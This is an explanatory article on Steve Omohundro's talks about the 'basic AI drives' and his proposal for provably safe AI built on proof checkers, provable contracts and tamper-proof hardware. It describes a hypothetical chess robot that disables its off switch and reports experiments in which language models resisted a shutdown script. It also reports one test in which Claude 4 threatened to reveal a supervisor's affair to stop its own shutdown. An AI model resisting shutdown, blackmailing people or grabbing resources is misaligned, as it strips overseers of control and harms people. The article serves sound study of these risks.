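# Steve Omohundro's interviews and talks on AI drives and provable safety

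## Who Steve Omohundro is and where he has made his case

Steve Omohundro, born in 1959, is an American computer scientist who trained as a physicist. Since 2007 he has publicly argued that advanced artificial intelligence will be dangerous unless people design it very carefully. His best-known claim is that an AI with almost any goal, even winning at chess, has reasons to protect itself, copy itself and gather resources unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies, which he calls the basic AI drives. Since 2023 he has spent most of his public appearances proposing a remedy in which AI is surrounded with hardware and software whose limits rest on mathematical proof.

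He has written papers on both subjects and has also discussed them in talks and interviews. Some of the talks and interviews survive as full transcripts, others as video or audio recordings, and a few only as slides with an abstract.

### From physics to AI safety

Omohundro earned degrees in physics and mathematics at Stanford and a doctorate in physics at Berkeley. He describes the work that followed in *Scientific Contributions*. At the computer maker Thinking Machines, he and Cliff Lasser designed StarLisp, a programming language for a machine with a very large number of processors. As a computer science professor at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, he co-founded the Center for Complex Systems Research and supervised students in machine vision. He was one of the seven original developers of the mathematics program Mathematica and wrote its three-dimensional graphics. At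 the International Computer Science Institute, he led the team that developed the programming language Sather, and at the NEC Research Institute, he helped build an early image search engine.

None of this was safety research, but one episode from the Sather years is relevant to his later safety work. Fifteen researchers and graduate students looked over a snippet of about 30 lines in the parallel version of the language for about six months before anyone noticed a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) said this was when he decided that "we don't want people determining when code is correct."

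By then he was running Self-Aware Systems, a company trying to build self-improving AI, meaning a program that understands its own workings and can change them. In 2011 he was president of Omai Systems, and in 2021 he was a research scientist at Facebook, now Meta, working on AI-based simulation. He is now founder and chief executive of Beneficial AI Research. In 2024 he received the Future of Life Award together with Batya Friedman, who studies how to build human values into technology, and the late James Moore, a pioneer of computer ethics. The award comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, is Omohundro's co-author on provable safety, so it is better evidence of his standing among allies than in computer science at large.

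In *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, the biography on his website, Omohundro also says he "invented self-improving AI" and "discovered the Basic AI Drives." The first claim is hard to reconcile with his Stanford talk, where he quoted the statistician Irving Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines designing better machines, and said that at least five groups were building such systems.

His claim to the drives is stronger, though podcast publicity has confused the date. According to the blurb for London Futurists' *Provably safe AGI, with Steve Omohundro*, he developed the idea during his time at Illinois. His own account all but rules this out. His Illinois technical reports date from 1988, and by December 1989 he was writing reports for the International Computer Science Institute. The two papers that introduce the drives date from 2007 and 2008. In StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with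 Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, he said that for the first half of a forty-year career he had thought AI "an unabashed good," and that he began to think harder about the consequences of success "about 20 years ago." He was speaking as that year's award winner, so he meant roughly 2004, about fifteen years later than the blurb implies.

### The early talks, 2007 to 2014

Omohundro first spoke to a big audience at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 9 September 2007. About 1,000 people attended, and more than 40 media outlets covered it. He sat on the advisory board of the organizer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) set out to persuade a general audience that we can use economic theory to predict how self-improving machines would behave, even though they sound wholly unpredictable.

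Six weeks later, on 24 October, he spoke at Stanford's computer systems colloquium, adapting the same material for engineers. He opened with software disasters, including a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket lost to a number overflow and 28 cancer patients in Panama who received too much radiation. He then presented self-improving AI as the cure for bad code, and turned to its dangers only near the end. When he described what molecular manufacturing might do, Eric Drexler, whose designs he was presenting, told him from the audience that he was "crediting the device with too much ability."

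Omohundro spoke for ten minutes on 3 March 2008 at a workshop at AGI-08, a Memphis conference attended by about 130 scientists, for researchers trying to build general-purpose AI. These were the people he most needed to convince, and he told them that every system under discussion at the conference was subject to the pressures he was describing. Another speaker, Hugo de Garis, asked the audience whether work should go "full speed ahead" even if general AI had a high likelihood of causing human extinction, and by Omohundro's account half of them raised their hands. Omohundro told that story on 19 March in a much longer talk to the World Transhumanist Association about AI and morality, in which he also worked through objections to his own proposals. The web page *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) includes transcripts of both talks.

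For the next few years he often spoke about cooperation, in economies and ecosystems as well as among machines. His list of talks also includes a keynote in December 2012 at an Oxford conference on the risks of general AI, where he used a chess robot to explain the drives. On 2 July 2013 he spoke in Oakland at the Effective Altruism Summit, a meeting of people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He gave a short introduction to the drives and to "techniques for promoting the good and preventing the bad." In about 2014 he was interviewed for the podcast Singularity 1on1. Singularity Weblog's *Steve Omohundro* introduced him to listeners as a scientist and entrepreneur exploring "the interface between mind and matter."

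Omohundro's talks and interviews then largely moved away from the drives. In a 74-minute interview with Mislav Juric on 1 September 2020, Omohundro (2020) spent about seven minutes on the reasoning behind them and more time on "personal AI," software that would bargain and filter information on its owner's behalf. His 2021 lectures were about generative models and probabilistic programming.

### The return to safety, from 2023

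On 7 May 2023 he returned to the subject with a short talk for a conference at MIT on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read what a neural network computes from its internal parts. In the talk's abstract, Omohundro called existing alignment methods very important but too "soft" to give hard guarantees, and proposed proof in their place. He and Tegmark published their proposal for provably safe AI that September, and he discussed it in Future of Life Institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), an episode of about two hours released on 6 October. The drives come up only after an hour and forty minutes in the chapter list, which gives some idea of his priorities by then.

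On 13 February 2024 he discussed the proposal on the London Futurists podcast. The show notes refer to Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected part of a chip, and to AI systems that do mathematics. That May he spoke twice to people already working on AI safety. In *Provable AI Safety*, Omohundro (2024) introduced the subject to an online seminar with 68 attendees. He also gave a session at the Virtual AI Safety Unconference (VAISU), held from 23 to 26 May. According to Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective*, 400 people registered but only about 60 to 100 took part in sessions, and participants voted his among the ten best. Omohundro has since pointed a critic to the recording as a summary of his approach, so it is a good place to start for anyone who wants to hear him make the case himself.

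StarTalk, astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's show, reached a very different audience. The Future of Life Institute supported the episode, which was meant to introduce the award winners. The hosts mostly asked about regulation, rogue states and whether they could sleep at night.

No appearance from 2025 or 2026 can be listed with confidence. Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Provable AI Safety* (2026), posted to the forum LessWrong in February, is almost certainly a recording of the May 2024 seminar. The two share a title and belong to the same series, which had changed its name, according to Horizon Events' *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars*.

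| Date | Appearance | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2007 | Singularity Summit | Full transcript, slides |
| 24 October 2007 | Stanford colloquium | Full transcript with remarks from the floor, slides |
| 3 March 2008 | AGI-08 workshop | Full transcript, edited |
| 19 March 2008 | World Transhumanist Association | Full transcript, edited |
| December 2012 | Oxford keynote | Video without its opening, slides, abstract |
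| 2 July 2013 | Effective Altruism Summit | Slides, abstract |
| About 2014 | Singularity 1on1 | Episode page with biography |
| 1 September 2020 | Interview with Mislav Juric | Video, audio, chapter list |
| 7 May 2023 | MIT conference | Short video, slides, abstract |
| 6 October 2023 | Future of Life Institute podcast | Video, audio, chapter list |
| 13 February 2024 | London Futurists | Audio; the podcast site Metacast advertises a transcript |
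| May 2024 | Provable AI Safety seminar | Abstract, recording |
| 23–26 May 2024 | VAISU | Video |
| 2024, exact date unclear | StarTalk | Full transcript, audio, video |

Even the transcripts need some care. Drew Reynolds produced the early ones, and both March 2008 texts carry a note that they were "revised for clarity and approved by the author," so they are closer to essays than to verbatim records. StarTalk's transcript is less edited and does not label the speakers, though the context usually makes clear who is talking.

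Omohundro published his early material mainly on the Self-Aware Systems website, which holds the transcripts, abstracts and slides. He answers critics of formal methods on LessWrong, often at length. In *Provably Safe AI*, he and Goldhaber wrote up their July 2024 discussion of the idea and projects that might advance it. He has also published notes in the journal *SuperIntelligence*, and he posts as @steveom.

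### Two ideas the rest depends on

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it. Someone deciding whether to go on a picnic might rate a picnic in the sun at 10, a picnic in the rain at 0 and an afternoon at home at 4. The *expected* utility of going is the average of the two picnic ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of rain is 30 percent, that is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is more than 4, so the person goes. If the chance of rain rises to 70 percent, the expected utility falls to 3 and the person stays home, even though their preferences haven't changed. Omohundro relies on this separation of what an agent wants from what it believes, and he called it "absolutely fundamental" in his talk to the transhumanists.

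His usual example is a chess program whose utility is the number of games it wins. That function is easy to write down, but it gives no weight to anything except chess. At the Summit he compared the designer to someone with a genie, who gets exactly what he asks for but may not want it.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a stated requirement, or specification. For an elevator, the specification might be that the motor never runs while the door is open. The controller allows the motor to start only if the door is closed, and the door to open only if the motor is off. The elevator begins with the door closed and the motor off. From there, the door can open or the motor can start. While the door is open, the only permitted move is to close it, and while the motor is running, the only permitted move is to stop it. None of these four moves leaves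 the door open with the motor running, which proves that this can never happen, however long the elevator operates. A thousand test rides could not prove this because they would cover only a limited period of operation.

A proof checker is a small program that checks whether each step of such an argument is valid. Finding the argument is usually the hard part, and a theorem prover does that. A difficult sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two. Because the proof itself can be checked, nobody has to trust the person or program that produced it, as long as the checker is sound.

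However, the proof applies only to the elevator "as modelled." If the door sensor sticks and reports "closed" when the door is open, the proof remains valid, but the elevator can still crush someone. The specification also doesn't cover a snapped cable. Omohundro acknowledged this limitation in the abstract of his Oxford keynote, writing that "such proofs are only as good as the models."

In 2007 Omohundro told the Summit that the choice of utility function was "the critical issue for us now." On StarTalk in 2024, he wanted AIs kept as mere tools, inside hardware limits that rest on physics and mathematical proof. His position changed gradually. In his 2011 abstracts, he already called formal methods "crucial" to the first, deliberately limited systems, which were then meant to help people design good utility functions for their successors.

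## From goals to drives: the argument of the early talks

Omohundro argued that a system that picks actions to reach a goal would end up resisting its owner's attempts to switch it off. He meant this argument to hold for any design, from neural networks to theorem provers.

### From self-improvement to expected utility

Self-improvement is unusually valuable to a system with a goal because the benefit lasts. A chess program that finds a faster way to search for moves will play better in every later game. Omohundro told his Stanford audience that any sufficiently powerful AI would therefore try to improve itself. But a botched change also lasts, and if it accidentally alters the goal, everything the system does afterwards will serve the wrong goal. So he expected these systems to study their own design closely and write out their goals explicitly before changing anything.

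At AGI-08, Omohundro called preventing self-improvement "a hopeless task," according to the transcript in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He considered locking a program out of its own code, or giving it a kind of revulsion at changing itself, but argued that if a change would serve the program's goal, any barrier becomes a problem to solve. The program could build a second program that includes the improvements, or run new code on top of the old code without altering it. These examples are persuasive about restraints that forbid one particular act, but less so about restraints in general, since they assume that the system is already clever enough to find a way round and has the access it needs.

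Omohundro then argued that self-improvement leads an agent to remove its vulnerabilities, which are patterns of choices that use up its resources and gain it nothing by its own values. By resources he meant space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. His example at the Summit was someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If each leg costs $5 in fuel and each move seems worth more than that, the driver will keep going around the loop. Each loop ends back in Palo Alto with $15 less, so a driver who starts there with $60 runs out of money after four loops.

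If the driver drops the preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley, the trip ends in Berkeley after the driver has spent $10. The remaining preferences rank the cities, so a simple utility function can represent them by assigning 0 to Palo Alto, 1 to San Francisco and 2 to Berkeley.

Uncertain outcomes create similar traps. Suppose a gambler thinks a horse is 60 percent likely to win and 60 percent likely to lose. He will pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if the horse wins, and another $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it loses. He spends $12 and collects $10 whatever the horse does. He can avoid such bets only if his beliefs obey the rules of probability.

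The expected-utility theorem generalizes these cases. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later other economists and statisticians, began with axioms that a rational chooser should accept. Omohundro pointed out at the Summit that an AI might not obey anyone's axioms, so he recast the theorem in terms of the vulnerabilities that result from breaking them. In his version, an agent with no vulnerabilities must act as if it had a utility function and a set of probabilities and always chose the action with the highest expected utility. He put the mathematics in an appendix to the accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, and wrote in its abstract that self-improvement makes systems converge on this architecture (Omohundro, 2007).

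Omohundro used a story from his youth to explain why people have not converged on rational economic behavior. A bird attacked its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car for hours, and came back every day for a month. Evolution removes faults like this only if they come up often enough to matter, and the bird's ancestors never encountered shiny bumpers. A self-improving system, he argued, could look for its faults before anything exposed them.

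### The drives and the chess robot

At the Summit, Omohundro described rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility." Four drives follow from this description: a system will tend to use its existing resources more efficiently, preserve itself so that it can keep using them, acquire more, and find new ways to turn them into what it values.

Omohundro's efficiency drive includes a rule for dividing resources, which he called the resource balance principle. For example, if a little more space would help the heart more than the lungs, a body does better with a bigger heart and smaller lungs, until extra space would help both equally. He illustrated the acquisition drive with his strangest example, a chess machine that tries to build a spaceship because most resources are in space. He hoped that the creativity drive might lead to music, love and poetry,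 but gave almost no argument for this.

Omohundro's chess robot, with some made-up numbers, illustrates what he meant by "unless explicitly counteracted" in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). Suppose the robot expects to win 100 games if left running, but there is a 10 percent chance that its owner will switch it off before it wins any. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 wins. If it disables the switch, it expects 98, because the effort would otherwise have won 2 games. A robot that values only wins therefore disables the switch, even if it has no fear of death and no instruction to protect itself.

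If the designer adds a penalty of 10 wins to the robot's utility function for tampering with the switch, disabling it is worth 88 wins, and the robot leaves it alone. Any penalty above 8 wins has this effect.

But the right penalty depends heavily on the chance of shutdown and the number of wins the robot expects. With a 1 percent chance of shutdown, leaving the switch alone would yield 99 wins, and the robot would need no penalty. If it expected 10,000 wins and the chance were 10 percent again, disabling the switch would raise the total from 9,000 to 9,998, and a penalty of 10 would not deter it. A penalty for tampering also doesn't stop the robot from copying itself to another computer or talking its owner out of pressing the switch.

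Omohundro did not always give the same list of drives:

| Tendency | Summit, 2007 | AGI-08, 2008 | StarTalk, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve itself | Efficiency drive | Starting point of the argument | Not listed |
| Survive | Self-preservation drive | Self-protection | Avoid being turned off |
| Keep its goals | Part of self-preservation | Separate, with exceptions | Avoid being changed |
| Gain resources | Acquisition drive | Listed | Listed |
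| Copy itself | Way to protect its goals | Predicted for the chess robot | Listed |
| Find new ways to reach its goals | Creativity drive | Not listed | Not listed |

Survival and resources are on every list. Creativity, which he said at the Summit pushed in a "much more human direction," disappears from the later ones. On StarTalk he was giving examples to a general audience, so the gaps in that column may not mean much. But by then he was mentioning only the drives that make an AI dangerous.

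### Guarding the goal

If a chess robot came to value checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is a worse outcome by its present goal. Omohundro expected almost every system to resist such changes, but at AGI-08 he gave three exceptions. The first is a utility function that refers to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the stored function equals zero. A system with that function does best by overwriting it. The second is a function that takes up so much storage that it is worth deleting the parts unlikely to matter. He found the third more interesting and credited it to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge, even revenge that would harm the agent, and show this desire to its opponent as a deterrent.

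In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) later added cases of duress. He suggested that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather have its goals partly rewritten than be destroyed.

Some people feared that AIs would instead cheat their own goals, a failure called wireheading after rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centers and refused food. A chess robot presumably keeps a count of its wins in memory. If its utility is that stored number, it can increase the number without playing chess. At AGI-08, Omohundro proposed defining utility by what happens in the world, so that changing the count achieves nothing. This works in principle, but the robot learns about its wins only through its sensors and memory, so the designer still has to define a real win in terms the robot can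 detect.

His remedy in these years was to choose goals and values carefully. He told the AGI-08 audience to build systems "not just with intelligence, but with wisdom," and at Stanford he said the values should include compassion for others and respect for human rights and property rights. At the Summit he compared the task to that of the American founders, who decided what rights people should have and then designed a constitution to secure them. He did not explain in any of the three talks how to turn compassion into a utility function.

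### Do real systems become maximizers?

The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the step from avoiding losses to maximizing expected utility, and traces the argument back to Omohundro. The version of the theorem he uses has four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in a loop.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, and keep B when the risk is large enough.
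- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of C.

Bales finds that nobody has shown violating continuity leads to a guaranteed loss. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some terrible outcome, and will still do so when the risk is 0.01 percent or smaller. That may be unwise, but the agent avoids the risk in return for its penny. The gap is fairly technical, and Bales suggests ways to repair the argument, such as treating continuity as a simplifying assumption.

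His stronger objection is that removing a vulnerability may not be worthwhile. A vulnerability does harm only if something exploits it. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of loop as the driver's, yet their companies survive in ruthless markets. Removing every vulnerability also takes computing power, and exact maximization is intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world. Finally, a system with looping preferences has to give one up to break the loop. A driver who stops preferring Palo Alto to Berkeley will later make choices between them that are wrong by today's preferences. The pressure to remove vulnerabilities therefore conflicts with the pressure to protect goals, and Omohundro does not settle in his talks which would be stronger.

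He conceded part of this himself. At AGI-08 he said that a system would remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources." In his slides for *Minds Making Minds*, Omohundro (2011) went further: "Full rationality is too expensive." He still expected systems shaped by a rational designer to show the same drives. Bales accepts that developers' efforts and competition will probably push advanced AI closer to maximizing, especially in situations it often meets. That is enough for the chess robot, which only has to rank 98 above 90.

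A critique titled *AI prediction case study 5* notes that Omohundro cites humans who want to improve themselves to support his thesis of a universal tendency, and argues that the many who don't should count against it.

Bales also raises a problem that applies even to fully rational systems. Any behavior can be modeled as maximizing some utility function. A robot that lets its owner switch it off, for example, can be modeled as maximizing a function that ranks being switched off highest. The theorem alone therefore does not imply that a system will resist being switched off, and the drives depend on a further claim about what AI goals are like. Omohundro's 2011 slides include such a claim among their assumptions, namely that utility depends on the state of the environment and that the system's actions are effective. He also excluded goals such as turning oneself off, which *The Basic AI Drives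 in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) called "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems.

### Does a maximizer seek resources?

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to test this part of the argument. They divide a universe into regions, and at each step an agent acts in every region. Its actions can use up or produce resources. Its total utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it follows the best plan its resources allow.

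Suppose people live in a region whose state makes no difference to the agent's utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan extracts resources from the region if the agent can do so without a lasting loss and if those resources make possible a better result elsewhere than it could get without them. The same is true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than Δu, the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. The chess robot's penalty failed in the same way when it was smaller than the gain from disabling the switch.

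In their toy example, each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, permanently ruining it, to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. If the people's region has four bits that the agent doesn't value, and another region has four 0s that it wants to be 1s, it burns all four of the people's bits to flip the others. If it does value 1s in the people's region, it still burns or flips nearly every 0 there, whatever pattern the people wanted.

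In this model, an agent takes Earth's resources if doing so yields a net gain, even when there are plenty elsewhere. This answers people who expect AIs to ignore Earth because space has so much more energy. By the same reasoning, the agent trades with people only while trade brings in more than force would.

Omohundro called this work "a great start," which is about right. The theorems apply to an agent that can find the best possible plan and stands outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems can't be used to predict when a real system with limited abilities would begin to behave this way. The model also handles survival crudely, because an agent outside the universe can't be destroyed unless someone adds a special rule.

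The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors. Thorstad says he could use the money too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He adds that an agent could seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity.

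Omohundro can reply that scruples like these are what he meant by counteracting a drive. The disagreement is then about what an AI will value if nobody takes special care. Omohundro imagined a short utility function that gives people no weight, while Thorstad has in mind language models that have absorbed much of human moral understanding. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the model refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can recognize a terrible plan, but it is much weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had the means to act.

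In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he doubts that the claim predicts much, because we often can't tell which option brings more power without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, which rules out the penalty that restrained the chess robot. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent that cares about people should take a shutdown request as a sign that carrying on may do harm.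 Omohundro's robot would learn the same thing from the request but ignore it, because its utility function doesn't account for harm.

### Do language models resist shutdown?

Thorstad also reviews the experiments, and considers the one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive. They asked 13 leading models to solve a list of math problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they told the model that the next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

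The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When they added that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when they said that the instruction took priority over any other.

Thorstad is unimpressed. He points out that the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Nobody stood to be harmed, the experiment used a single task, and only one model remained stubbornly resistant. That last point is less reassuring than it sounds, because Omohundro's claim is about what happens before anyone counteracts the drive, and at that stage all three of the most capable models resisted in most runs.

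A follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) is harder for him to explain. They found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the strengthened instructions also told them they could shut down by continuing to use the command. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped out. If the models had been protecting themselves, this should have made them resist more. Confusion about conflicting instructions explains the result better, although the models were also under strong orders to comply.

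Anthropic's blackmail test of Claude 4 in 2025 looks more like what Omohundro predicted. The model had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. That is hard to explain as a misread instruction, but the scenario was artificial, and the testers had planted both the shutdown plan and the means of stopping it.

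## How proofs are meant to constrain a powerful AI

Omohundro's remedy for the drives is to limit what an AI can do. The limits should hold whatever the AI's goals are and however capable it becomes.

### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

Omohundro's early plan, which he called Safe-AI Scaffolding, was to start with deliberately limited systems. In a 2011 abstract, he listed four properties he wanted to prove about the first systems, each of which counters one of the drives: they run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions, and improve themselves only within precise limits.

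By 2014 Omohundro was basing the strategy on the claim that even superintelligences are "constrained by mathematical proof and cryptographic complexity." Ten years later, he told StarTalk that the only things he was sure a sufficiently powerful AI could not subvert were the laws of physics and mathematical proof. He had reason to leave out cryptography, since he said in the same interview that a group at Meta had used AI to break some of the new codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Most cryptography also relies on the unproven assumption that certain problems are hard to solve. His designs still use cryptographic keys almost everywhere, so they depend on more than physics and mathematical proof.

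No AI can produce a valid proof of a false statement, such as that 91 is prime, when 7 × 13 = 91. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) build their whole proposal in *Provably safe systems* on this fact. They also argue, more debatably, that because a computer has a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find it. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of those axioms.

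They are right about a fully specified machine, since one could in principle check every state, as with the elevator's four moves. But such a proof may be impossibly long. A device with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So an engineer who fails to find a proof can't conclude that the device is unsafe. A better response is to build machines simple enough to have short proofs.

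### The provable contract, step by step

The clearest description of the mechanism comes from Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, an essay he wrote in 2025. A provable contract works as follows:

1. People write the rules in a formal language such as Lean.
2. The AI proposes an action and attaches a proof that the action obeys the rules.
3. A proof checker, running on secure hardware or a blockchain, tests the proof.
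4. The contract carries out the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise does nothing.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI control a drug pump, under the rule that a patient must never receive more than 40 mg in any 24-hour period. The pump's log shows one earlier dose, 10 mg given 20 hours ago. The AI proposes 2 mg an hour for 12 hours, starting an hour from now. It is easy to prove that this plan follows the rule. All the doses together come to 10 + 12 × 2 = 34 mg, so no 24-hour period can exceed the limit.

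If the AI proposes 3 mg an hour, the same sum gives 46 mg and the easy proof fails, but the plan is still safe. Any 24-hour period that includes the old dose ends within four hours from now, so it includes at most four new doses, for a total of at most 10 + 4 × 3 = 22 mg. Any period without the old dose includes at most 12 × 3 = 36 mg. The AI has to find this argument, but the checker only has to verify it.

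At 4 mg an hour, the patient would receive 48 mg in 12 hours. No valid proof exists, so the pump won't run at that rate, even if this patient needs 48 mg.

A hostile AI could still harm the patient by giving no drug at all, unless the contract also sets a minimum dose. The pump must also control the log and the clock, because an AI that could edit the log could "prove" almost any dose safe.

Omohundro and Tegmark describe provable contracts as a generalization of smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed transactions on a blockchain. A smart contract has to spell out what happens in every situation, while a provable contract only states limits and leaves the AI free to choose any action within them.

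### Why the AI need not be trusted

In his essay, Omohundro cites a 708-line program that checks proofs in Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. The program confirms that each step of a proof follows from axioms or earlier results by substituting expressions for variables. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a shorter checker, of 300 lines, whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. A competent programmer could read either one in full.

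Finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If a proof is 40 symbols long and each symbol can take two values, there are 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. Guessing an intermediate result that splits the proof into two halves of 20 symbols shrinks the search to two sets of about a million candidates each. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to become good at guessing such intermediate results, much as human mathematicians are.

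Even a hostile AI can't defeat the check by submitting bad proofs, no matter how many it submits. But people still need to trust the rules, the checker and the hardware the checker runs on.

Omohundro hopes to use the same method to get reliable answers from "untrusted AGIs running on untrusted hardware in untrusted countries." Such a system would send back an answer with a proof that the answer is correct. If the proof is very long, techniques developed for blockchains can compress it into a short certificate, and some also hide any secret information used in the proof. These certificates are usually a little weaker than the full proof, because they leave a tiny chance of accepting a false claim and often rely on cryptographic assumptions.

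Checking every action would be slow for a machine that acts thousands of times a second. Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s, avoids this by attaching the proof to a program. For the pump, the program might add up the doses of the past 24 hours before each new one and block any dose that would take the total above 40 mg. The total starts below the limit and no permitted dose takes it above, so the program can never break the rule. The hardware checks this proof once, stores the result, and lets the program run for years.

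Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work of producing such code into four tasks: discovering a good method, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They would have AI do everything except the specification, which people would write with AI's help. The last two tasks were the hard ones in 2023. People had written and verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, but only with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort."

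### Why he does not try to verify the neural network

Omohundro doesn't expect the natural alternative, proving that the AI itself is safe, to work for large neural networks. He has used a very small example to explain one of the difficulties.

Interval arithmetic is a way to bound the result of a calculation that takes little computation. It tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity could take, using the worst case at every step. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. But interval arithmetic treats the two x's as if they could differ, so it gives a minimum of 0 − 1 = −1 and a maximum of 1 − 0 = 1, or the interval [−1, 1].

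Splitting the input tightens the bounds. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into n equal parts, x lies between k/n and (k + 1)/n in each part, and the bounds on x − x become −1/n and 1/n. Ten parts give [−0.1, 0.1], and a thousand give [−0.001, 0.001]. This is practical with one input, but with 100 inputs, each split into ten parts, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations to check.

In the discussion below the 2024 post by Goldhaber and Omohundro, a critic argued that bounds of this kind become too wide to be useful for a large language model. The model's rounding errors also depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Engineers normally treat these errors as random, but a proof against an adversary would have to allow for the worst combination, which the critic thought could change the model's behavior dangerously. Omohundro replied that advanced theorem provers could find much tighter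 bounds than interval arithmetic. The critic agreed that some improvement was possible, but pointed out that tracking every correlation takes exponential time.

Omohundro's main answer was that the network doesn't need bounds. The AI can be arbitrarily complex as long as it produces a program, a control policy or a simple network, with a proof that this product meets the safety requirements. An AI that can't do so should not act in dangerous settings. The critic thought that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive," even after a huge effort to improve verification.

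How damaging this is depends on how widely the rule applies. A proof for a drug pump costs little, and the limit is easy to state. A proof would cost far more for an AI that runs a company's computers or negotiates with its suppliers, where nobody has a short list of permitted actions. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by AI chips and the factories that make them. Competitiveness hardly matters for the first two. But they also wanted a global standard under which powerful hardware won't run any code without a proof, which is the broad version the critic had in mind. They would accept the expense, and asked whether human survival was worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. A company can't accept it alone if its rivals don't, so they would make the standard compulsory.

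The 2023 paper also proposes a more ambitious plan to replace neural networks with verified programs after training. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has found a good method, ordinary software can carry it out just as efficiently. An AI might write its own method as code, or researchers might extract the method from the network's internals. Tegmark described a small success in a December 2023 talk. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automated tool to turn the learned method into a Python program, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

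Addition has a compact method, but nobody knows one for conversation or medical diagnosis. The paper concedes that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and that by then it may be too late. Omohundro's later emphasis on checking actions and small programs is more modest and therefore more plausible.

### Tamper-proof, mortal and throttled hardware

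A proof about software gives no protection if someone can open the device and replace the chip. The 2023 Future of Life Institute episode has chapters on tamper-proof hardware, "mortal and throttled AI" and a "least-privilege guarantee." *Provably safe systems* also covers all three, and calls a device "provably compliant hardware" if a provable contract governs its operation.

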